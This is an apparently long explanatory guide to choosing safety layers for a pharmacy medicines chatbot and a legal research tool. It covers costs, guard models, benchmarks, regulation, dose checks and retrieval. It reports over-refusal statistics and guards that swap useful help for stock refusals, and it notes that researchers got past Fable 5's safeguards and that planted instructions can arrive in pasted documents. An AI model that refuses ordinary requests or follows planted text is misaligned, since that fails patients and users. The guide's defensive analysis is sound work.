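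Each escalation costs $3, as much as the computing for about 450 requests. A more expensive model could therefore save money if it safely handled more cases itself. Moving to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, would add about $18,400 a month. The chain would recover that if escalations fell from 2% of requests to below 1.4%.

Caching cuts the cost of the system prompt and examples here from $8,800 a month to $440. A team that picks different examples for each request loses most of this discount on them, and would pay up to $4,800 a month for eight examples instead of $240. Caching also weakens a common argument for fine-tuning, that a tuned model doesn't need examples in its prompt, because removing them here would save only $240 a month.

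Reasoning can cost more than any layer in the prompt. Google counts reasoning tokens as output, as other developers commonly do. If Sonnet 5.5 used 1,000 reasoning tokens before each answer, the bill would rise by $10,000.

The next table gives the main model's cost for the same service at list prices from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It leaves out the cost of the guard and the small cost of storing the cached text.

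| Main model | System prompt and examples, cached | Everything else | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December 2026 | $330 | $2,250 | $2,580 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $660 | $4,500 | $5,160 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $440 | $6,000 | $6,440 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $880 | $6,000 | $6,880 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $880 | $24,000 | $24,880 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $4,400 | $30,000 | $34,400 |

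These figures assume that every model divides text into the same number of tokens, which is only roughly true. A pharmacy chain that must keep patients' data in one country may also pay more. Anthropic charges 10% extra to process data only in the United States, and OpenAI adds 10% for regional processing on its recent models.

Even with GPT-6 Astra, escalation would outweigh computing if an hour of a pharmacist's time cost more than about $35.

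### What errors cost

A guard's false refusals can cost far more than running it. Each percentage point of false refusals affects about 10,000 requests a month. If half of those requests lead to a three-minute call from the patient to a pharmacist, the calls take 250 hours and cost $15,000, while the two guard checks cost $260. A guard that cost ten times as much to run would still save money if it reduced false refusals by half a percentage point.

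The cost of a missed danger is harder to estimate, but a team can calculate what it pays to prevent each one. Suppose a guard adds one percentage point of false refusals and stops 20 dangerous answers a month. The chain pays $15,260 a month, including running costs and phone calls, or about $760 for each dangerous answer stopped. That seems worth paying if those answers could put patients in hospital.

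Overlap between layers affects cost as well as safety. If other layers would have stopped 19 of the 20 anyway, the chain is paying $15,260 to prevent one.

### How much delay each layer adds

Instructions and small classifiers add little delay. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) timed both with Mistral 7B, a small open model. The classifier took about 0.1 seconds to check a finished answer, which the model took roughly 7 to 9 seconds to write.

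Adding four safety instructions without the classifier reduced the average response time by 0.7 to 1.1 seconds. The instructions probably led to shorter answers, since a longer prompt does not speed a model up by itself. These times come from programs running locally on one graphics processor, so a commercial API would add network delays.

Examples lengthen the prompt, as instructions do, and Anthropic says that caching reduces both delay and cost. According to Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning adds almost no work when the model answers, because the developer has already done the training.

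Fixed checks vary most in how much delay they add. Looking up two drugs in a table is nearly instant, but a failed check sends the answer back for another draft, which could double the wait. In the clinical systems that Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed, such loops took up to 88 seconds. A pharmacist needs three minutes for each escalated case, and the patient also waits while the case is in the queue.

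A team can shorten the wait by checking the question while the model writes its draft. The patient then waits only for the slower of the two, but the chain pays for drafts it later discards. Anthropic's fast mode can also shorten the wait, producing output up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the usual price, but it isn't available for Sonnet 5.5.

### Changing a layer

A product team can edit an instruction in minutes, but the edit can affect answers on other subjects. Running 1,000 test questions through the whole service costs about $7 in computing, or half that with Anthropic's discount for work that isn't urgent. Having a pharmacist review every answer for three minutes would take 50 hours and cost $3,000. The team can avoid most of that cost by using rules that a program can check.

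Changing a fine-tuned model takes much longer. Suppose pharmacists write or correct 1,500 answers, roughly the number of notes that Frydman-Gani and colleagues used, at five minutes each. That takes 125 hours and costs $7,500. OpenAI charges $100 an hour to train o4-mini, an older reasoning model, so even ten hours of training would cost much less than the data. The team then has to check that the new model is still safe on other subjects, and in medicine a regulator may also need to review the change.

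The tuned model also costs more to run. For a tuned o4-mini, OpenAI charges $4 per million input tokens, $1 per million cached input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. The medicines service would cost $15,200 a month on it, or $12,800 without the examples, about twice as much as on Sonnet 5.5.

### Searching the settings automatically

Testing by hand limits how many versions of a product a team can try. In Abdulkadir's proof of concept, published in December 2025, a program chose which versions to test. Each of four safety instructions could be on or off, and a filter had three settings, making $2^4 \times 3 = 48$ combinations. Abdulkadir first tested all 48 on 50 requests for malicious software, 50 jailbreak attempts and 50 harmless requests.

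A search program called Optuna then looked for the combination with the lowest score on

$$S = 0.4\,M + 0.4\,J + 0.1\,H + 0.1\,T.$$

$M$ and $J$ are the shares of malware requests and jailbreak attempts that got a harmful answer, $H$ is the share of harmless requests whose answers the classifier labelled harmful, and $T$ is the delay. Abdulkadir put all four on a common scale. Optuna ran 24 trials with 10 requests of each kind, and Abdulkadir then retested the best five combinations on the full sets. The search found settings about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time.

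Most of this saving came from using fewer requests, not from the search method. Testing all 48 combinations on 10 requests of each kind would have taken 1,440 answers. The search took 720, and the retest added 750.

The safety results are also hard to trust, because the same classifier filtered the answers and graded them. On the "mild" setting, the filter replaced an answer with a refusal whenever the classifier's score reached 0.5. Few of the final answers should then have scored as harmful, yet the classifier still counted about 90% of jailbreak attempts as successful. It scores the request and the answer together, so it was probably labelling many refusals as harmful because of the hostile requests before them. The "strict" setting replaced answers only when the score reached 0.8, so it was more lenient than the mild one.

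The idea is still useful, and it is affordable at current prices. If the pharmacy chain had 240 combinations of instructions, examples and thresholds, testing each on 500 questions would cost about $800, so the chain could try them all without a search program.

The hard part is grading the answers reliably, which takes a person or a model other than the one that filters them. Under Abdulkadir's weights, a gain of one percentage point against malware would justify a loss of up to four on harmless requests. Those weights would suit a pharmacy poorly, because nearly all its requests are harmless. The team should also keep some questions out of the search to test the winner, because the best of 240 combinations may owe part of its score to luck.

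### Replacing the underlying model

Changing the model affects every layer. In the table by Xu and colleagues, all nine filters and system-prompt defences can transfer to another model, but none of the seven fine-tuning defences can. A team that changes models can keep its training answers but has to repeat the training and validation.

A defence that transfers to a new model may still work differently. The mitigation prompt that Omar and colleagues tested made a bigger difference to GPT-5 than to GPT-4o. Examples that helped the old model may worsen the new one's answers. A separate guard will label the same text the same way, but its rate of false alarms can change because the new model will write different text. A fixed check may reject good answers if the new model words its warnings differently. Any probe that reads the old model's internal numbers has to be rebuilt from scratch.

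The bill can rise even if the price per token stays the same. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models may use up to 35% more tokens than earlier models for the same text. A 35% increase would raise a monthly model bill of $6,440 to about $8,700. Longer answers also raise the bill, by $1,000 a month on Sonnet 5.5 for every extra 100 tokens per answer.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

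Developers usually give notice before they retire a model, but on 12 June 2026 customers lost access to two Anthropic models without notice. The US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were unaffected.

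The government used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

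The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on its own platform the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests now went to Opus 4.8. A team that had tested Fable 5 before the withdrawal would have needed to test it again, even though its name had not changed.

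Few regulated products can have depended on these models, which had been out for only three days. But a team can't rule out a similar order against an established model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, developers' flagship products can be suspended with little warning. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that the government had still not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

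Pharmacists could not take over during such an outage. In 18 days the medicines service would receive about 600,000 questions, and answering them at three minutes each would take 30,000 hours. The chain therefore needs a second model that it has already tested with its own prompt, examples and checks. Another Claude model would have been enough in June, because the order covered only two Claude models. A model from a different company would also protect the service if all of Anthropic's models became unavailable, but its prompt would probably need more changes.

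Some products already depend on more than one model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many questions about biology and cybersecurity go to an Opus model when the safeguards flag them. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. Questions about medicines could plausibly trigger the biology safeguards, so if the pharmacy chain built its service on Fable 5.2, it would also have to validate the fallback model, because some patients would get their answers from that model.

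## Choosing layers for medical products

A medical product can harm patients by giving dangerous help or by failing to give help they need. A team that measures only dangerous help will keep adding stricter layers, which can make the product withhold more of the help patients need. Tests published in 2026 measured both kinds of harm.

### Dangerous questions in medical language

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedHarm, a set of 1,100 dangerous medical questions, with 110 in each of ten categories such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to a pregnancy. About 40% sound as if they came from a clinician or a forensic investigator. The others ask directly or use role-play. Language models drafted the questions, and people with medical training removed the implausible ones and rewrote the rest.

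The researchers put the questions to 15 models. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each answer contained anything unsafe, and whether it gave concrete instructions that someone could follow. On a sample of 200 questions, it agreed with human labels 91% of the time on the first judgement and 88% on the second. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable harmful instructions |
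|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B (medical) | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Grok-4.3 | 8.7% | 6.5% |

Medical training doesn't have to make a model dangerous. UltraMedical and Medical-Finetuned both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but one lost most of its safety and the other lost little. Aloe-Beta started from the base model, which gave unsafe answers 59.7% of the time, and became safer after training on data that included safety-focused medical examples.

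The comparison can't show which part of UltraMedical's training caused the damage, because it uses published models from different groups rather than controlled training runs, and the models differ in their data and methods. Li and colleagues also capped some fine-tuned models' answers at 128 tokens instead of 512, which left less room for harmful detail.

An overall rate of unsafe answers can mislead a team choosing a model for one subject. Grok-4.3 gave unsafe answers to 75.5% of the questions on chemical and biological weapons. These made up about 83 of its 96 unsafe answers, and its rate across the other nine categories was about 1.3%. GPT-5.5 did better overall, but its three weakest categories were drug interactions, chronic poisoning and deliberate overdose. Since weapons were not among them, its rate outside the weapons category must have been above 3%. Grok-4.3 may therefore have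 been safer on the subjects a pharmacy deals with.

### What guards added

Li and colleagues also tested four guards on the dangerous questions and on 1,000 harmless ones. The last column uses the base-rate formula from the section on outside checks, assuming 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful.

| Guard | Dangerous questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
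| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 46.0% | 0.2% | 19% |

Some of the published figures disagree. The counts beside the percentages imply that ShieldGemma blocked 94.9% of dangerous questions and Granite Guardian 96.6%. The paper's appendix gives lower false alarm rates of 6.4% for Llama Guard, 1.3% for ShieldGemma and 0.1% for OpenAI's tool. At those rates, about 1.5%, 7% and 32% of their flags, respectively, would be right. OpenAI's tool blocked at most two harmless questions, so its figure is especially imprecise. The harmless questions came from a US medical licensing exam, and patients write very differently.

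At a million requests a month, Llama Guard would block about 74,000 harmless requests to stop 986 dangerous ones. Under the earlier budget's assumptions, the extra calls to pharmacists would cost about $111,000 a month. If the service ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the dangerous requests would have got a safe answer without the guard. The guard reduced that model's unsafe answers from 1.6% to 0.1%, so it would prevent 15 unsafe answers a month, at about $7,400 each. A guard is worth more when the model's own safety training is weaker. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, which gave unsafe answers 38.9% of the time without a guard, the same guard would prevent 388 a month, at about $290 each.

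OpenAI's tool raised fewer false alarms, but its misses overlapped heavily with the better models' failures. It missed 54% of the dangerous questions, so it would have left 54% of those models' unsafe answers in place if its misses had been unrelated to their failures.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no guard | Expected with OpenAI's tool if misses were unrelated | Measured with OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
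| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 11.2% | 18.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 33.4% | 34.0% |

The tool worked about as well as multiplication predicts for the two models with the most unsafe answers. It made no measurable difference for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probably because that model already refused the plainer requests and the disguised ones got past both layers.

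Guards also changed what people got in place of a harmful answer. Li and colleagues scored *safe helpfulness*, which measures whether an answer gives useful guidance without harmful detail. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2 out of 100 on its own and 1.3 with Llama Guard added, because a blocked question got only a stock refusal. The researchers tested only dangerous questions, so the drop doesn't show that the guard made answers to ordinary questions worse. But some people who ask about overdoses are thinking of taking one, and a stock refusal gives them no help. A product team can fix much of this by writing a better reply for blocked questions that includes a crisis line, a poison centre's number and a way to reach a pharmacist.

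### Emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how urgently it advised patients to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions: one with only symptoms and history, and one that added findings such as blood tests. Each version had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. This made 960 interactions. Three physicians set the correct urgency for each scenario, from staying at home to going straight to an emergency department.

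ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to an emergency department. The 64 answers covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a buildup of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of the 128 answers under-triaged the patient.

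The 52% figure therefore suggests a weakness with conditions that are dangerous because of how they are developing, and is not a rate for emergencies in general. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign of respiratory failure, then discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

It also recommended a doctor's appointment in 83 of 128 answers to patients who could safely have stayed at home, though it never recommended an emergency department to these patients. In borderline cases, the advice changed in 13.3% of answers when a friend or relative commented, compared with 3.3% without a comment.

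ChatGPT Health has a separate layer for suicide risk, a banner that links to a US crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on seven scenarios, each in two versions, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions. In one scenario, a patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 variants of that message without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results, even though the results had no bearing on the danger.

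Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes a researcher who called the alerts inverted because they appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. That conclusion is based on a handful of patients whose messages also differed in other ways. The result with and without laboratory values is stronger evidence because it compares the same patient.

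The extra text may have diluted the warning signs, as it did for the guards in the LongGuard tests, but Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test that explanation. The medicines service could have the same problem, because it pastes a medication record and leaflet passages around each question. The team should run the crisis check separately on the patient's own words and test it on pairs of messages that differ only in irrelevant detail.

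### The dispute over the 52%

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It added that access was limited and that it was still improving the product before a wider release.

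OpenAI has a point about the format. The researchers' prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and ruled out clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied how the patient described the case and how the model had to answer. These are the results for the four emergency descriptions behind the 52%:

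| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

When the models answered the rewritten cases in free text, every error was advice to see a doctor soon rather than wait for weeks or stay at home. Typical answers told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to an emergency department if a glucose or ketone test was high. The language models that graded the answers had to turn this advice into one letter, and often chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed two such answers judged them safe and appropriate.

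Free text sometimes looked better. In a smaller study with one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 answers restricted to a single letter. An earlier version of the paper concluded from such results that natural conversation restores performance, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew that general claim after the larger replication.

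Their work shows that nobody should treat 52% as the share of emergencies a chatbot misses. It doesn't rule out problems with ChatGPT Health, which they could not test because it was unavailable in their region. It also doesn't affect the crisis banner results, since a banner either appears or doesn't.

Tests of other products also found missed emergencies, though fewer. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, ran the same 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that retrieves medical sources. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, but it also recommended too much care for 68.0% of patients who could have stayed at home. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers respiratory questions and reports under-triage in 8% of high-risk answers from ChatGPT-5.5,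 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1, with 50 answers from each.

Real patients may fare worse than these tests suggest because they don't know which details matter. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes an Oxford study in which members of the public consulted chatbots about invented cases. Only 43% made the right decision about what to do next. One participant described the worst headache they had ever had, and the chatbot told them to go to an emergency room. Another described the same life-threatening condition without saying the headache was their worst ever, and was told to take aspirin and stay at home.

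A medical product therefore needs to ask about warning signs instead of waiting for patients to mention them. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that return a probability for each permitted category. The models received the patient's demographics, main complaint, risk factors, and answers to questions about warning signs. With a 5% error margin, the best model could decide whether there was an emergency for about half of users. One error in 20 is too many when telling patients they are safe. The medicines service could use such a model only to send likely emergencies to urgent care at once, while continuing to question everyone else.

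### What the answers leave out

Most guards look for harmful content, but the most serious medical errors are often omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Its latest version has 100 cases, each with ten variants that change details without changing the right advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for how appropriate they were and how much harm taking or omitting them could cause. The benchmark counts harm as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

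The researchers tested 20 general models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical sources. Following the worst system's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a critical test, and the rest were harmful recommendations, such as a dangerous drug.

The omission figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The harm estimates also assume that a doctor would treat the answer as complete. Still, a control that recommended nothing had more potential for harm than any of the models, so a product that refuses every hard question would do badly on this test.

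*IatroBench* (2026) also separates harm by commission from harm by omission. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for commission, on a scale where 3 is the worst, but 1.13 for omission. Claude Opus averaged 0.16 for commission and 0.79 for omission. These two models would have ranked as the safest in the test if it had measured only commission.

The NOHARM results also suggest which layers help with omissions:

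- Clinical retrieval tools did better than general models. They may also have had carefully written system prompts, so the benefit may not come from retrieval alone.
- A prompt asking for complete advice helped the general models. The clinical tools often did better without it.
- Review by a different model beat a model's review of its own work by 2.6 percentage points on average. The gains depended on having a strong model do the final review. This small advantage fits Yang's finding that judges from different companies still miss many of the same cases.

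Human review does not reliably catch omissions. In a randomised study, 101 physicians wrote plans for NOHARM cases with AI or with conventional resources. The plans written with AI did better, but they often left out good recommendations that the AI had made. Had the physicians included all of the AI's recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the AI's own. A pharmacist reviewing an escalated question may similarly overlook a missing warning in a fluent draft. The review screen could list the required points and show which ones the draft covers.

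*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026), a review of 44 studies published up to April 2025, reports more favourable results for human review, which reduced fabricated or false statements by 85–95%, compared with 30–50% for retrieval. The studies used different measures, and only 11 were of high quality. The results also concern false statements, which a reviewer can spot in the text. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the text marks them.

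### Which rules apply

In the United States, the rules depend heavily on who uses the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decisions, let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and not analyse medical images or signals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The revision gives more freedom to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

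The medicines service can't use this exemption because it advises patients. A version that gave drafts and sources only to pharmacists would have a better claim to it. A service that only found leaflet passages might not count as a device, but one that reads a patient's record and warns against a particular drug is much more likely to. The FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements against some low-risk software for patients, so the pharmacy chain should ask the agency about its design before launch.

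If the service is a device, some changes to it may need a new FDA review. A *predetermined change control plan* can avoid that. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The plan might cover monthly updates to the interaction table, with a fixed set of tests that each update must pass. It would not cover a developer's unannounced change to the underlying model, which is another reason to use a fixed version of that model.

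The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2026 it has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. High-risk systems are subject to stricter duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An AI medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs decisions about treatment. Systems for emergency patient triage are also high-risk.

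Under the original timetable, the high-risk duties applied to triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A company planning a European launch should confirm which dates now apply. The existing rules for medical devices apply in the meantime.

US states have added narrower rules:

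- California's AB 3030 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to label AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt.
- California's AB 489 forbids AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional. Calling the medicines service "your online pharmacist" could break this rule.
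- Illinois bans AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. Nevada has a similar ban on AI mental health care.

A fixed check can add a required label to every message and search for forbidden titles. Keeping the service from providing therapy is harder, because patients mention distress while asking about antidepressants. Doing so requires instructions, a crisis check and a person the service can refer patients to.

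### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has allowed an AI system to do more than the medicines service would. A state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The company says the pilot is the first of its kind in the country. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

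Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This rules out, for example, oral isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. A short list limits the harm from unforeseen errors, and ordinary code can enforce it whatever the model writes.

Physician review loosens in stages:

| Patients | Physician's role | Highest error rate compatible with no errors so far |
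|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves every prescription first | About 3% after 100 patients |
| 101–500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | About 0.6% after 500 patients |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column, which is not part of Utah's rules, uses the same 95% calculation as the earlier example of 1,000 test questions and assumes that the physician notices every error.

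In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription, but in the second, the physician may discover it only after the patient has started treatment. This delay may be acceptable for most creams, but an error with warfarin could kill someone before the review. A weekly sample is also better at finding common problems than rare ones. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and a physician checked 50 a week, the chance of seeing at least one error in a given week would be about 39%.

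The pilot's approach would suit the medicines service with two changes. The stages should depend on the error rate as well as the number of patients, and the service should return to the stricter stage after a serious error. Each group of medicines should also pass through the stages separately, because 500 good answers about hay fever tablets are little evidence that the service's answers about insulin will be good.

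### Checking doses and interactions

The medicines service may not change a dose, but it has to mention doses when it explains a label. A fixed check can compare every dose in a draft with a trusted record:

1. Find each amount in the draft, with its medicine, unit and frequency.
2. For a prescribed medicine, compare all of these with the prescription.
3. For a medicine bought without a prescription, compare them with the leaflet's limit for the patient's age.
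4. Add up the daily amount of each active ingredient across everything the patient takes.
5. If anything exceeds a limit, fails to match or can't be read, hold the answer and ask the patient or escalate.

The fourth step uses a simple sum. If one dose of product $i$ contains $q_i$ milligrams of an ingredient and the patient takes $n_i$ doses a day, the daily total is

$$D = \sum_i q_i n_i.$$

Suppose an adult takes two 500 mg paracetamol tablets three times a day and a cold remedy containing 1,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. The tablets provide 3,000 mg a day and the cold remedy 2,000 mg. Each amount is below the usual adult limit of 4,000 mg a day, but the total of 5,000 mg exceeds it. A check that looked at one product at a time would let both answers through.

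How often a patient takes a drug matters as much as the amount. Patients who take methotrexate for arthritis usually take it once a week, and taking the weekly dose every day can be fatal. A check that compared only the number of milligrams would pass "10 mg a day" for a patient whose prescription is 10 mg a week. The check also needs to compare units, since confusing micrograms with milligrams changes a dose by a factor of 1,000.

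Reading a dose from ordinary language is the weak point, because a patient may write "two of the white ones" and the draft may say "your usual amount". A team that uses a language model to extract doses should choose a different model from the one that wrote the draft, and test how often both misread the same sentence. Code should then do the arithmetic and the comparison.

The interaction check has a similar weak point, because a pharmacy's record may not include medicines from another shop or herbal products such as St John's wort, which interacts with many drugs. Before answering a question about a new medicine, the service should ask what else the patient takes and what they recently stopped taking. Fluoxetine, an antidepressant, can still interact with other drugs weeks after the last dose.

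The team must also decide which interactions deserve a warning. If the table lists every known interaction, most answers will carry warnings, and patients may stop reading the warnings. Pharmacists could sort the pairs into those that require a conversation before the patient takes the new medicine, those that need only a warning, and those that can go unmentioned. The check must also recognise each ingredient in a combined product.

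### Layers for each failure

The table assigns layers to the seven failures introduced at the start. Where possible, it pairs a language model with something that fails for different reasons, such as code or a person.

| Failure | First layer | Second layer | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering outside the scope | Instructions with a list of permitted topics | A classifier that labels the topic and refers other questions elsewhere | Off-topic questions answered |
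| Leaving out required content | A checkable instruction about interactions | The interaction check | Missing warnings, and warnings with no listed interaction |
| Stating a false fact | Current leaflet passages in the prompt | The dose check, and pharmacists' review of a sample | Claims that the leaflet doesn't support |
| Judging badly in an unforeseen case | A model that does well on the chain's own hard cases | Questions about warning signs, with escalation | Serious errors found by pharmacists |
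| Helping a user who means harm | The model's trained behaviour | A guard with few false alarms | Harmful answers that get past both |
| Obeying planted text | A model that resists it | Fixed checks on the answer | Success of planted instructions in test documents |
| Refusing a harmless request | High thresholds for blocking | A pharmacist for uncertain cases | Refusals of patients' ordinary questions |

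In-context examples support several of these layers, especially by showing when to escalate. Fine-tuning is not one of the layers because a prompted model with outside checks can cover the same failures, and because MedHarm shows how badly some medical versions of a model can turn out.

Patients can also introduce false facts. The prompt should include a one-line warning like the one in the Omar study, but the warning may not catch a misremembered dose, so the dose check compares the draft with the prescription rather than the patient's message.

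Planted text is less of a threat here than in a law firm because the chain controls the leaflets, but it can still arrive in a letter or web page that a patient pastes in. The chain could refuse pasted documents at first and allow them once it has tested the service against hidden instructions.

Unforeseen cases remain the hardest. A patient who missed a blood-sugar tablet and hasn't eaten for two days would pass the interaction check, and the dose in the leaflet would be correct. The service would discover the danger if it asked about eating, vomiting and new symptoms before giving any advice on missed tablets. Code can make sure it asks, and any worrying reply can go to a pharmacist. Asking every patient would be tedious, so the team could limit the question to medicines for which a missed meal or illness changes the advice.

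A medical service needs to handle suicide risk separately. It should run a crisis check on the patient's latest message alone and on the whole conversation, and show a crisis line if either check detects a risk. False alarms do little harm if the service still answers the question when the answer is safe. For example, a patient who asks for the largest safe daily dose of paracetamol would see both the helpline number and the dose.

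The chain could start with 50 common medicines and have pharmacists approve every answer before patients see it. The pharmacists should record what they change as well as whether they approve, because an added warning shows what the original answer left out, and a count of rejected answers would not show this.

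## Choosing layers for legal products

A citation in a legal memo can be wrong in several ways, and legal products can also do harm with accurate citations. A team should plan for at least these failures:

1. *An invented case.* The memo cites a decision that no court ever made.
2. *A real case that does not support the claim.* The decision exists, but the court decided something else.
3. *Law that has changed.* A higher court has overturned the case, or the legislature has amended the statute.
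4. *The wrong jurisdiction.* The memo answers a question about Ohio law with a decision that binds only courts in California.
5. *A breach of confidence.* The assistant uses one client's files to answer a question for another.
6. *Personal legal advice to a layperson.* A tenant asks a public chatbot whether to sign an agreement with the landlord, and the chatbot recommends signing.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a claim is reliable only if its citation is real and the source supports the claim for the right jurisdiction, date and court.

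### Retrieval, step by step

Most legal research products use *retrieval*, in which the product searches a trusted collection and the model answers from the results. For example, a lawyer might ask whether an employer in Ohio can dismiss someone for reporting a safety hazard.

1. *Search the collection.* A program looks for relevant passages in court decisions and statutes. It can miss the leading case if the collection lacks it or if the court used different words, such as "retaliatory discharge".
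2. *Put the best passages in the prompt.* A passage may contain only part of the court's reasoning. If it sets out the employer's argument and stops before the court rejects it, the model may take the argument for the law.
3. *Write an answer from the passages.* The model can misread them, or add something it remembers from training.
4. *Cite a passage for each claim.* The model can attach a correct claim to the wrong case or page.

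If each step worked 95% of the time and their failures were unrelated, all four would work only 81% of the time.

The search program can compare words or meanings. Keyword search scores a passage by how many of the question's words it contains, giving rare words more weight. Embedding search has a model turn each text into a list of numbers and then compares the lists. A common measure for a question $q$ and a passage $d$ is

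$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert},$$

which is close to 1 when the model represents the two texts similarly. Embedding search can connect "fired for complaining" with "retaliatory discharge". Keyword search is better at finding an exact case name or section number.

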